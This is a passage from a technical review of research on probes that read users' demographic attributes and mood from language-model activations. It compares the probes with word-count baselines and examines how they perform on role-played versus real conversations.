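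The results look different as logits, the weighted sums that the sigmoid turns into probabilities. A probability p has a logit of ln(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 0.50 has a logit of 0. Equal steps in the logit represent equal amounts of evidence.

| Message | Probability of "male" | Logit | Change from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 0.94 | 2.75 | |
| "As a dad of three" | 0.996 | 5.52 | +2.77 |
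| "As a mum of three" | 0.50 | 0.00 | −2.75 |
| "My husband and I" | 0.97 | 3.48 | +0.72 |
| "My wife and I" | 0.95 | 2.94 | +0.19 |

"Dad" and "mum" move the probe by almost exactly the same amount in opposite directions, each changing the odds by a factor of about 16. If the neutral message had started at 0.50, "dad" would have brought it to 0.94 and "mum" to 0.06. The asymmetry comes entirely from the starting point, which is 2.75 logits toward male, so a woman has to supply that much evidence before the probe is undecided.

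The last two rows are harder to explain. "My husband and I" should make a female user more likely, yet the probe's output moved towards "male", and further than for "my wife and I". The output may reflect the male word "husband" rather than the likely gender of someone who says it. These are single phrases, though, and the difference between 0.95 and 0.97 might not persist across many sentences.

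The default may come from the model or from the probe. Chen and colleagues' data contain no neutral users, so a probe trained on them never learns to return "can't tell". Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes had a "no information" class. With it, Llama 3.1's probe assigned a gender in fewer than 1% of neutral conversations, but Gemma's did so in 96%, mostly male. The extra class can therefore make a large difference, but it doesn't always remove the default.

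Holmov and colleagues found a male default using labels taken from the models' own answers. They averaged the user representations from many conversations and decoded the average. In all three models, the result was a male, European, middle-income user with benign intentions, though the probes gave high confidence only for the intentions. Much of the data came from real ChatGPT conversations, so Holmov and colleagues think the default reflects the typical user there.

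Neplenbroek and colleagues' age probe predicted "child" in every neutral conversation for Gemma and in 90% for Llama, even though it had a "no information" class. Models can show the same bias in their written answers. When *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* asked Llama-3.2-3B to name the user's age group, the model overwhelmingly answered "child", even for conversations that the probes classified correctly.

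### Emojis, typos and five-star hotels

A single emoji moved the gender probe more than any other edit. It shifted the logit by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.035 for a random edit, and had a larger standardised effect than explicit disclosure, slang or emotional phrasing. It changed the prediction in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female.

An average emoji wouldn't change the probe's prediction for a typical neutral message, since subtracting 0.62 from 2.75 leaves 2.13 logits, still a 0.89 probability of "male". The changed predictions must come from messages that started closer to 0.50 or from unusually large shifts. In one example, adding an emoji to a question about staying calm during flight turbulence took the probe from 0.88 "male" to 0.90 "female", a shift of 4.2 logits, nearly seven times the average. Moving the emoji to the middle of the message kept 89% of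 the effect in the gender and socioeconomic tests, so most of the effect doesn't depend on the emoji being next to the token that the probe reads.

The other probes responded to different features:

- **Education** depended most on grammar. More complex sentences raised the estimate, while typos lowered the predicted class in about 8% of pairs.
- **Socioeconomic status** responded to prices, but unevenly. Luxury terms such as "five-star" changed the prediction in 6 of 10 pairs, and budget terms such as "cheapest" in only 1 of 16. As with "dad" and "mum", a difference in starting point could produce this gap even if the words carried equal evidence.
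- **Mood** followed explicit emotional language, but the probe only partly separated the user's own mood from the general tone of the conversation.

British or American spelling and expanded contractions ("I am" for "I'm") had almost no effect on any of the five.

With probes retrained on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, the edits had a similar pattern of effects, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 against the original results. The effect sizes varied more, and the emoji's standardised effect on gender was less than half as large in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B as in the original. The similar pattern may show that different models represent users alike. But if all the probes were trained on the same role-played conversations, it may partly reflect how GPT-3.5 portrays women.

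The probes' readings can also change quickly within a conversation. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* found that "I like dinosaurs and eating candy" was enough for the age probe to predict "child", and that a request for fun things to do in retirement led to "older adult" in the later layers. It also tested chats in which a second person takes over after two messages. When the new user announced the change, as in "this is his mother", the age probe switched almost at once. Without an announcement, it took up to two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group. A probe that follows the most recent age-related nouns would behave this way, whereas a lasting estimate of one person would probably change more slowly.

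### Which layer a probe can read

Accuracy generally rose with depth in Chen and colleagues' LLaMa2Chat. In Llama-3.2-3B, the age probes improved up to the middle layers and then stayed high. Some of this rise is unavoidable, so it doesn't by itself show that the model gradually infers the user's attributes. A reading probe always uses the final "is" of the same added sentence, and before the first layer the vector for "is" is the same in every conversation, so a probe there can do no better than guessing. Accuracy has to rise once attention brings in information from earlier tokens, whether that information is a judgment about the user or just a trace of the word "retirement".

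The one-edit tests on Llama-3.2-3B also tracked how this information moves through the model. For the pairs with the largest effects, the researcher copied activations from one version of a message into the other, one layer and position at a time, and measured how much of the difference in the probe's output remained. In early layers, the difference came from activations at the edited words. The information typically reached the final token around layer 16 of 28 for emojis and explicit disclosures, and around layer 6 for contractions and formality.

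A probe that averages over all the tokens can work before this happens. In the same model, the style probe in *It's How You Ask* reached 96% after the first layer and peaked at layer 5. Before the first layer it was at chance, which is odd, because averaged word vectors should already differ between a message with several hedges and one with none.

Even among probes that read the last token, the best layer depends on the model. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found it about halfway through Magistral and GPT-OSS, but about four fifths of the way through Qwen3 and OLMo2. Testing only one fixed layer can therefore understate how accurate probes can be on a given model.

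### Programming skill

The same method extends to attributes that aren't demographic. One project trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to tell novice Python programmers from experts. ChatGPT wrote 400 single messages about 50 tasks, such as fixing a loop that misses its last element, and was told not to mention the user's experience or the task's difficulty. The probe at layer 16 classified 88% of the test messages correctly. That is lower than Chen and colleagues' scores for gender, which also has two classes. The lack of explicit clues could explain the difference, but so could the small training set of 280 messages.

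In a small comparison, the probe classified all 20 messages correctly, while asking the model directly gave 16 correct answers. But the probe did poorly in conversations with several turns, and it classified a message containing only punctuation as an expert's with complete confidence. Probes in the earliest layers also scored highly. The researcher suspected that they were detecting message length or a few words that ChatGPT tends to use when playing novices or experts.

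## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from wording alone?

Wording alone could account for nearly all of the probes' accuracy on Chen and colleagues' role-played conversations. In October 2026, Garg trained a classifier on only the words and letters of those conversations, without using a language model. It predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status about as accurately as the probes on LLaMa2Chat had. The probes may still have detected something beyond wording, but we can't tell from their accuracy.

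### A probe on word counts

Garg's classifier receives each conversation as a list of numbers, one for each word, each pair of neighbouring words and each run of two to four characters. Each number reflects how often the item occurs in the conversation, and items that occur in most conversations count for less. This weighting is called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). Character runs help the classifier with words it has rarely seen. For example, "gran" occurs in both "grandson" and "grandma", so a positive weight on it favours "older adult" in both cases. The same weight would also favour "older adult" for a user who asks about granola.

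Logistic regression then learns one weight per item. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses a similar baseline for probes that detect unsafe requests, and notes that such a classifier works like the probe but weighs word counts instead of activations. Garg also tried decision trees and a small neural network on these features, but the linear classifier performed best every time.

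| Attribute | Text classifier (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe's accuracy falls within the text classifier's interval, and every control probe scores below the text classifier. The comparison isn't exact, because Garg used the released files, which contain more gender conversations than Chen and colleagues describe, and split them into new training and held-out sets. But the reading probe's two-point lead on gender equals only about ten of Chen and colleagues' 480 held-out conversations.

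A single model wrote both sides of each conversation, so the assistant's replies could have revealed the label, for instance by addressing the user as one would a child. But the text classifier still scored 0.98 for age, 0.91 for gender, 0.98 for education and 0.95 for socioeconomic status when given only the user's messages.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg proposes reading any probe score against two reference points. The *floor* is the score that some declared set of simple inputs already allows, which here means the wording. The *ceiling* is the best score possible from the full input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

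U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 for a probe at the floor, 1 for a probe at the ceiling, and negative for a probe below the floor. Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling for user attributes and set it to 1. For the gender reading probe, this gives (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25. Garg reports 0.27, calculated from unrounded figures. For the other reading probes, U is 0.11 for age, −0.24 for education and 0.14 for socioeconomic status.

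These values of U are very unstable because the floor is so close to the ceiling. If the true floor for gender were 0.89, the bottom of its interval, U would be 0.45, and if it were 0.94, the top, U would be 0. U is just as sensitive to the ceiling. If a few of the role-played users gave no sign of their gender, so that even a perfect reader would score only 0.96, U would be 0.5. Garg therefore relies on the raw scores for these probes rather than on U.

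The floor measures how much a classifier can learn from the wording of the labelled conversations, which may be less than the wording contains. Garg's classifier is trained only on those few thousand conversations, whereas a language model also has whatever it learned in training about how retired people talk, which could raise a probe's accuracy above the floor. This is unlikely in Chen and colleagues' data, because a few thousand examples are enough to learn how GPT-3.5 writes a retired person.

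Some well-known probes score higher than baselines that use only the input text. For the coordinates of places around the world, a classifier given only the spelling of the names explains 61% of the variation, while probes on two Llama-2 models explain 88% and 91%. For Othello, Garg's baseline is a classifier that uses who placed each disc but doesn't account for later flips. When pieces are labeled black and white, it scores 0.80 and the linear probe scores 0.74. When they are labeled "my piece" and "your piece", the baseline scores 0.81 and the linear probe scores 0.99. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.97 from activations and 0.83 from TF-IDF, and attributes the gap to phrases like "not bad", whose meaning word counts don't capture.

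*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it is more accurate than both a text classifier and a baseline that always guesses the most common class. All four control probes fail this test, and the reading probes pass or fail by margins too small to trust.

### The style of the generating model

To test whether some of the wording cues come from how a particular model writes its characters, Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's. Accuracy was 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status, well below the floors for the pooled data. Garg concludes that part of the cue is the generating model's style, not the attribute.

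The size of the drop overstates the role of style, though, because LLaMa2Chat's conversations can also be harder to classify for a classifier trained on them. Garg's scores for each source make it possible to separate the two effects:

| Attribute | GPT-3.5 only | LLaMa2Chat only | Trained on GPT-3.5, tested on LLaMa2Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
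| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

(The released files have no LLaMa2Chat conversations for education.)

For socioeconomic status, style could plausibly explain the whole drop in accuracy. LLaMa2Chat's conversations are as easy to classify as GPT-3.5's, but the cues differ enough to lower accuracy by seven points. For gender, nearly all of the drop comes from LLaMa2Chat writing men and women who are harder to tell apart. A classifier trained on LLaMa2Chat's own conversations reaches only 0.77, and training on GPT-3.5's instead lowers accuracy by about one point. For age, each cause accounts for about half of the drop. The classifiers trained only on LLaMa2Chat's conversations may have had fewer conversations to learn from, in which case style matters somewhat more than these differences suggest.

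Even after the switch, the text classifier does far better than guessing, which would give 0.25 for age. Most of the cues therefore work for both generators. They could be real signs of age, such as a mention of homework, or stereotypes shared by two models trained on similar text.

Chen and colleagues' published accuracies pool conversations from GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat, so they don't show how the probes do on either set. Gender in LLaMa2Chat's conversations would be the most useful case, because the floor there is 0.77 and a probe could exceed it by up to 23 points. If a probe still scored 0.94 there, the result would be hard to explain by wording. Training the probe on GPT-3.5's conversations and testing it on LLaMa2Chat's would be informative for the same reason. Activation probes sometimes hold up better than text classifiers when the data changes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions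 with Activation Probes* (2025), a TF-IDF classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than the probe on separate evaluation datasets.

### Does accuracy that rises with depth rule out wording?

Chen and colleagues found that their probes' accuracy generally rose from early to late layers, and took this as a sign that a probe "is not simply picking up information from the raw conversation text". The reasoning is that the words are all present at the start, so a probe that relied on them should do as well in the first layers as in the last.

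Higher accuracy at later layers doesn't show that the reading probe detects more than wording. The probe gets its input from only one position, and attention carries information from the user's words to that position gradually across layers. Even a probe that only detected the word "retirement" would therefore improve with depth. The inference would hold if the probe had access to all the words at every layer.

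*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) tested BERT on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", where only the plural noun "pictures" determines whether the verb is "do" or "does". The experiment blanked out the verb and probed the vector at the blank in each layer for singular or plural. The probe's score rose steadily through the layers, even though one word in the sentence determines the label. In a version of BERT with extra training on the task, the score rose most at layers 4 and 9, where the model was also drawing more heavily on the noun. Unlike a chatbot, BERT reads in both directions, but both have to move information between positions.

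Late-layer activations also retain plenty of information about wording, which a probe can use. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared each sentence's activations with those of a paraphrase and those of a sentence that shares most of its words but means something else. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the activations were often closer to those of the sentence with shared words. This became less common in the later layers but never disappeared. Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the token at each position. These did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered.

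How a probe's highest accuracy compares with a text classifier's is more informative than the fact that its accuracy rises with depth. The accuracy of Chen and colleagues' reading probes rises with depth, then levels off at about that of the text classifier. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) gives stronger evidence that a probe can detect more than wording, using a task of sorting written descriptions into ten emotions. A TF-IDF classifier scored 54.6%, a probe on the model's input vectors scored 54.5%, and a probe on layer 11 scored 63.6%. In that case, the later layers add nine points that neither word counts nor word vectors supply.

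### Older checks on probes

Researchers questioned what probe scores mean long before anyone probed for users' ages, and they devised several checks. Most of these checks address a different question from Garg's.

*Control tasks* measure how much a probe can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gives each distinct word a fixed random label, which a probe can only memorise. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

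| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising. Hewitt and Liang also warned against comparing layers by accuracy alone. Probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate on parts of speech than probes on its second, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second layer. Accuracy on the first layer may be higher only because words are easier to recognise from it.

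This check is much weaker for whole conversations. A probe can score well on randomly labelled words by memorising their labels, because the same words recur in the test data. Each conversation occurs only once, so any probe trained on shuffled conversation labels will drop to chance on new conversations, however much its real score depends on wording. In *From Encoding to Generation*, a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6%, where chance is 10%, even though TF-IDF reaches 54.6% on the real labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents a large gap between real and random labels as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Garg's word counts would easily pass that test on the age data, with 0.98 on the real labels and about 0.25 on shuffled ones, yet they contain no representation from a language model.

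Probing untrained networks, such as the random copies of BERT in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, shows how much of a probe's accuracy doesn't depend on the language model's training. Random weights can preserve wording well. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) cites work in which untrained networks beat many trained ones at tasks such as predicting which words a sentence contains. If a probe does better on the trained network, training made a difference, but possibly only by helping the network carry the user's words to the last token more efficiently.

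*Input-embedding probes* use the vectors that the model assigns to words before the first layer. For a conversation, a researcher can average these vectors over all tokens. A probe trained on the average is close to a word-count classifier, except that related words have similar vectors, so what the probe learns from "grandson" partly applies to "granddaughter". This baseline therefore includes some of the language model's own knowledge, which Garg's floor leaves out.

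*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addresses a weakness in subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's. If activations contained only information missing from the words themselves, a probe on them would score below the baseline, and the subtraction would suggest that they hold nothing new. Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations together, so any improvement must come from something the activations add.

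In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers under the usual comparison. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word vectors faded, while the information that depends on context lasted into much deeper layers.

The same could be true of Chen and colleagues' control probes. The one for education scored 0.93 against a floor of 0.97, so either the last token has lost some of the useful wording or the probe can't extract it. The token might still hold something that the wording classifier misses. Adding the token's activations to the word counts, a method called conditional probing, would show whether it does. Garg used this method on Othello but not on the user attributes. In Othello, the activations added nothing for black and white pieces and 18 percentage points for "mine" and "yours".

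However, conditional probing doesn't measure the largest possible gain from adding the activations, so it can't distinguish a worse representation from harder data. Garg showed this with small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies. When the simulated data became noisier, the largest possible gain fell from 0.62 to 0.33, and the measured gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The model recovered about 95% of the possible gain both times, although the drop in measured gain alone would suggest that it had lost about half of the information.

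### Conversations that could separate wording from a user model

When wording alone predicts a user attribute accurately, a probe's high score doesn't show whether the model represents that attribute. A probe on Chen and colleagues' conversations would score about 98% if LLaMa2Chat formed an excellent estimate of every user's age, but it could score the same if the model formed no estimate and merely carried the user's words forward. Garg concludes that the accuracies can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents these attributes. Chen and colleagues' steering experiments are separate evidence, since they don't depend on how well wording alone predicts the attributes.

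Better data would consist of conversations from which a careful reader can work out the user's attribute but a word-count classifier can't. Removing every clue would make the classifier fail, but then even a perfect user model couldn't give a probe a good score. Ordinary chats tend towards this problem. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), a language model listed attributes of users from their conversations, and human annotators accepted fewer of them for real chats than for synthetic ones.

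Changing the wording between training and testing helps show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from wording alone. Garg's reanalysis gives an example from research on whether models represent truth. Probes trained on statements comparing the size of two numbers still reached 97% on statements about Spanish translations, while a text classifier trained on the same number statements was at chance. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti similarly trained probes on users who state their gender and tested them on users who mention only a name or a job. A text classifier trained on "I'm a woman" should learn next to nothing about "nanny", so their results are harder to attribute to wording than Chen and colleagues' are. However, the input vector for "nanny" may already carry an association with "woman", and a probe on the input embeddings would be the right way to check.

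A second way to test this is to make the wording misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that identify which capabilities a request calls for, using 220 requests whose surface cues suggest the wrong answer. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right about the property each request was designed to disguise 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the stronger text classifiers.

Neplenbroek and colleagues wrote misleading conversations, such as one in which a user says he is a man but asks about stereotypically female hobbies. Both cues are still wording, but a text classifier trained on the users' introductions would probably still return "male" because of the words "I'm a man". Gemma's probe often switched to "female". These errors are informative because the probe's training data contained no hobbies, so the probe could not have learned to link hobbies with gender from that data.

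A stricter test would make the attribute depend on two cues that are useless separately. Suppose each user mentions a twin brother or a twin sister, and a few sentences later says that the two of them are of the same sex or of opposite sexes:

| Twin | Same sex | Opposite sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Brother | User is male | User is female |
| Sister | User is female | User is male |

If all four combinations of "brother" or "sister" with "same" or "opposite" are equally common, each word appears as often with male users as with female ones. Logistic regression on word counts then learns no useful weight for any of these words and does no better than chance. A linear probe on averaged input vectors would also do no better than chance. Any reader can work out the user's gender by combining the two words, so the highest achievable accuracy is close to 1.

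A more flexible text classifier could still memorise the four combinations, so the test conversations should use a different puzzle, such as a user who played Romeo or Juliet at school and says whether the part matched their sex. The comparison should also include an untrained copy of the network, because random layers can combine cues by accident. The probe should read the end of the user's own message, as the control probes do, because a sentence that asks about gender might prompt the model to solve a puzzle it would otherwise have ignored.

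## Do probes trained on role-play work on real people?

Probes trained on role-played chats also work on text by real people, but their accuracy varied across the few direct tests. Gender probes were almost as accurate on Reddit comments as on role-played conversations. In live chats with 19 people, the probes' readings were wrong much more often. Larger collections of real conversations suggest that this is partly because most people reveal far less about themselves than a character written to display an attribute.

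### Reddit comments and a live dashboard

*What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 workshop paper by Chen, Wu and colleagues, trained gender probes only on role-played conversations, then tested them on Reddit comments by people who had reported their own gender. The probes were right 89.5% of the time. The 2024 gender probes had scored 91% and 94% on role-played users, so accuracy was only a few points lower on real people, even though their comments weren't chats.

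How impressive this is depends on the comments. If men wrote 80% of them, a probe that always returned "male" would score 80%. Gender is also easy to infer from a comment that mentions "my wife" or states the writer's gender. The most useful comparison would be a text classifier trained on the same role-played chats and run on the same comments. Garg's classifier matched the probes on role-play but lost accuracy when a different model had written the conversations, and it might lose more on Reddit. If the classifier scored far below 89.5%, the probes would have picked up something more general than how GPT-3.5 writes men and women.

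In Chen and colleagues' 2024 dashboard study, nineteen people chatted with LLaMa2Chat-13B while a display beside the chat showed the probes' readings. After six turns, the displayed attributes were right 78% of the time, compared with 91 to 98% on role-played conversations. The role-played conversations averaged 7.5 turns, so length doesn't explain the difference. Part of the 78% may also have been easy to get. If most participants were adults who had been to college, a display that always showed "adult" and "college" would usually have been right about two of the four attributes.

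Averaged over all turns, the display was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. A male default, like that of the Llama-3.2-3B probes in *What gives you away*, would produce a gap in this direction, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. If the averages weight the four attributes equally and only the gender reading differed, that reading would have to be right about 47 percentage points more often for men than for women. The sample is also small. With around ten people in a group, changing the display from always right to always wrong for one person would lower the group's average by about ten points.

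### Chats from people who filled in a questionnaire

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek et al., June 2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B using PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset, which have thousands of conversations with people who reported their own demographics. Because the training data included no role-played users, the results don't show whether probes trained on role-play work on real people. They do give an idea of how well such probes could do, since a probe trained on invented users is unlikely to do better on these chats than one trained on the chats themselves.

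Each layer had its own probe, which used the activations at the last token. Many participants had several conversations, so Neplenbroek and colleagues put all of each person's conversations in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a probe could score well by matching a particular person's style to the age given for that person in the training data.

They compared each probe with random guessing and with always choosing the most common class. Their measure, macro-F1, gives the second strategy a low score. If 80% of participants belong to one of three classes, always choosing that class is right 80% of the time, but its F1 is 0.89 for that class and 0 for the other two, which averages to about 0.30.

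In some of the later layers, the probes generally beat both baselines, but the best macro-F1 scores were only around 0.4 with all the classes included, and for Gemma on the Community Alignment chats most stayed below 0.3. Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained probes on balanced pairs of classes, where random guessing gives 0.5. The best scores were around 0.7, although many of the pairs were extremes that should be easy to separate, such as people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55. English proficiency, the attribute that shows most directly in how someone writes, was the easiest to predict.

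The probes could be at fault, so Neplenbroek and colleagues also gave the PRISM conversations to a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and asked it to pick the user's demographics from a list. It answered for 7,481 of the 8,011 conversations. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, and the last column shows how many percentage points better Kimi did than always choosing the most common class.

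| Attribute | Random guessing | Always the commonest class | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 50.0 | 58.9 | 70.4 | +11.5 |
| Gender | 33.3 | 49.8 | 58.6 | +8.8 |
| Marital status | 25.0 | 59.3 | 58.3 | −1.0 |
| Religion | 25.0 | 59.9 | 58.8 | −1.1 |
| Age | 33.3 | 52.8 | 50.5 | −2.3 |
| Ethnicity | 25.0 | 73.2 | 68.4 | −4.8 |
| Education | 33.3 | 59.7 | 33.0 | −26.7 |

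Kimi did better than always guessing the most common class, but only for gender and English proficiency. It chose "male", "18 to 34" and "native speaker" too often, and never chose "55 or over". GPT-4, an older model, agreed with the gender label 93% of the time on Chen and colleagues' role-played chats.

Much of this drop must come from the conversations themselves. One PRISM participant asks how to earn extra money to pay off his credit card, and then how to stop overspending. He is a man, but nothing in those questions shows it. No probe can detect what the text doesn't reveal, so a low score is weak evidence about whether the model forms estimates of its users. It does show that we shouldn't expect probes to match their 90-odd percent role-play scores on ordinary chats.

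### Topic as a stand-in for demographics

People talk about different topics depending on who they are. In PRISM, younger participants asked more about job searches, men asked more about AI and popular culture, and women asked more about recipes and travel. A probe trained to identify women in these chats could therefore do better than chance by detecting whether a chat is about recipes.

A chatbot can also treat groups differently because of topic alone, without estimating anything about the user. To measure this, Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions to the end of each conversation, such as what starting salary to ask for in a job the question describes. They compared the answers that pairs of PRISM users received. The table gives the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to two users.

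| | Same demographic group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Discussing different topics adds about $180 to the gap between the figures recommended to two users, while being in different groups adds $3 to $14. Chats about job searches led to lower recommendations, which helps explain why younger users got slightly lower figures on average.

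The Community Alignment chats partly test this account. The organisers assigned most of the opening messages at random, so in those chats the topic can't reveal who the user is. For the demographics recorded in both datasets, the advice differed significantly between groups in 28.3% of comparisons there and in 48.3% on PRISM, where people had more freedom to choose their topic. But topic doesn't explain all of the difference. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added it to a regression that predicts the advice, the influence of the demographic features fell by only about 14%.

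### The user's gender or the model's guess?

All these scores measure whether a probe's reading matches the person, but a dashboard may need a reading that matches the model's guess about the person. Suppose a model gets the gender of four in ten users wrong. A probe that read the model's guesses perfectly would score only 60% against the questionnaires, while another might score 75% by using information that the model doesn't use in its guesses. A dashboard built on the second probe would mislead people. It would show "female" to a woman whom the model was treating as a man, and she would have no reason to correct it.

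The user's true attribute is still the right target for other purposes, such as finding out what a company could learn about its customers from stored activations. But a claim about a *user model* requires labels that come from the model.

### How Belief Self-Distillation works

Holmov and colleagues published a method for this in September 2026, called Belief Self-Distillation. They defined 13 attributes. Five are demographic, such as gender and income, and the other eight concern how the user approaches the conversation, such as trust in AI, emotional state and whether the user means harm. They used about 58,000 conversations and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The method has four steps:

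1. **Ask the model what it believes.** After each conversation, the researchers put at least four multiple-choice questions to the model about each attribute. The wording varies, and the options rotate so that every value appears under every letter. If the model gives "benign" a probability of 0.9 as option A and 0.7 as option B, the researchers record the average, 0.8, and the model's preference for the letter A cancels out.
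2. **Compress the activations.** One copy of the model, the *teacher*, processes the conversation alone. At one chosen layer, its last-token activations form a vector h of 4,096 numbers. A matrix A, the *read map*, turns this into a vector of only 128 numbers, v = Ah.
3. **Give the result to a copy that hasn't seen the conversation.** This copy, the *student*, receives only a question about the user. A second matrix B, the *write map*, expands v to full length again, and the researchers add the result to the student's activations at the same layer, so that h becomes h + Bv.
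4. **Compare the two sets of answers.** The student answers the question, and training adjusts A and B until its probabilities match those from the first step. The weights of both copies stay fixed.

The comparison in the last step uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If b is the model's belief and q is the student's answer, it is

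D(b ‖ q) = Σ b(i) · ln(b(i) / q(i))

with the sum running over the possible values of the attribute. Suppose the belief is 0.8 "benign" and 0.2 "adversarial". A student with no information might answer 0.5 and 0.5, which gives 0.8 · ln(1.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.4), or about 0.19. If it answers 0.75 and 0.25, the divergence falls to about 0.007, and a perfect match gives 0.

The student is not given the conversation, so its only information about this particular user comes from the 128 numbers. Training therefore keeps the information that affects the model's answers about the user and does not reward keeping the rest.

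The quality of the labels depends on the questions, and changing a question's wording or the order of its options changes the answer fairly often. On average, 72 to 78% of the versions of a question produced the majority answer. Agreement was highest for the user's intent, at 92 to 95%. The rotation also has a small flaw for attributes with three values, such as gender. The procedure uses four versions of the question but only three orders, so one order counts twice and a preference for a letter doesn't cancel completely.

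Holmov and colleagues read a belief by training ordinary linear probes to predict the model's preferred answer from the 128 numbers. On new conversations, these probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.66 to 0.68. Probes on the full 4,096 numbers did slightly better, and probes on random vectors scored 0.32. The compression helps with steering but makes reading slightly less accurate. A standard linear probe on the full 4,096 numbers is enough for reading a model's beliefs, provided that its labels are the model's own answers.

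### Stated cues and natural chats

Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on those answers performed very differently from probes trained on stated cues. In the stated-cue data, a user might say they don't have much money and then ask why tax returns are mandatory. The table gives the results for both sets of probes on both kinds of data.

| Model | Labels in training | Macro-F1, stated cues | Macro-F1, natural chats | AUC, natural chats |
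|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stated cues | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Model's beliefs | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | Stated cues | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | Model's beliefs | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Stated cues | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Model's beliefs | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

On natural chats, the probes trained on stated cues do little better than guessing, which would give a macro-F1 of about 0.34 and an AUC of 0.5. Their low AUC shows that they rank users badly, so a misplaced cut-off alone can't explain the result. A probe that ranked users correctly but had the wrong cut-off would have a low macro-F1 and a high AUC.

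Part of the gap arises because the correct answer is defined differently in the two tests. It is what the user said for the stated cues, but the model's answer to the multiple-choice questions for the natural chats. A probe that perfectly tracked what users say about themselves could still be marked wrong on the natural chats whenever the model's answer differed.

The change of target probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because the belief-trained probes face the same change in the opposite direction and lose much less. Llama's probes rise from 0.70 to 0.72, while OLMo's fall from 0.70 to 0.65 and Qwen's from 0.72 to 0.58. To help separate the effects, researchers could ask the models for their beliefs about the users who state an attribute, which would change the target but not the conversations. They could also run both sets of probes on PRISM, where the participants' own answers are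 known.

The near-perfect scores on stated cues are also weaker evidence than they appear. Holmov and colleagues tested the probes on new tasks but reused the phrasings from training, only four for each value of an attribute. A probe could score 0.99 by recognising a few dozen sentences that hardly any real user would write.

Holmov and colleagues based their probes for stated cues on those in *Reading Between the Prompts*, by Neplenbroek and colleagues. Neither study uses role-played conversations, in which evidence of an attribute is spread across the whole chat and users often hint at it without stating it. Chen and colleagues' probes, which were trained on such conversations, might therefore score above 0.4 on natural chats.

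The test data is also only partly "natural". About 27,000 of the 58,000 conversations are real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. The other 31,000 are adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. Holmov and colleagues added them because harmful intent is rare in ordinary chats. A text classifier should easily tell the two sources apart from the words alone, so it might also predict the models' beliefs about intent quite well. The wording floor therefore matters for beliefs as well as for true attributes.

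### Beliefs that show in what the model writes

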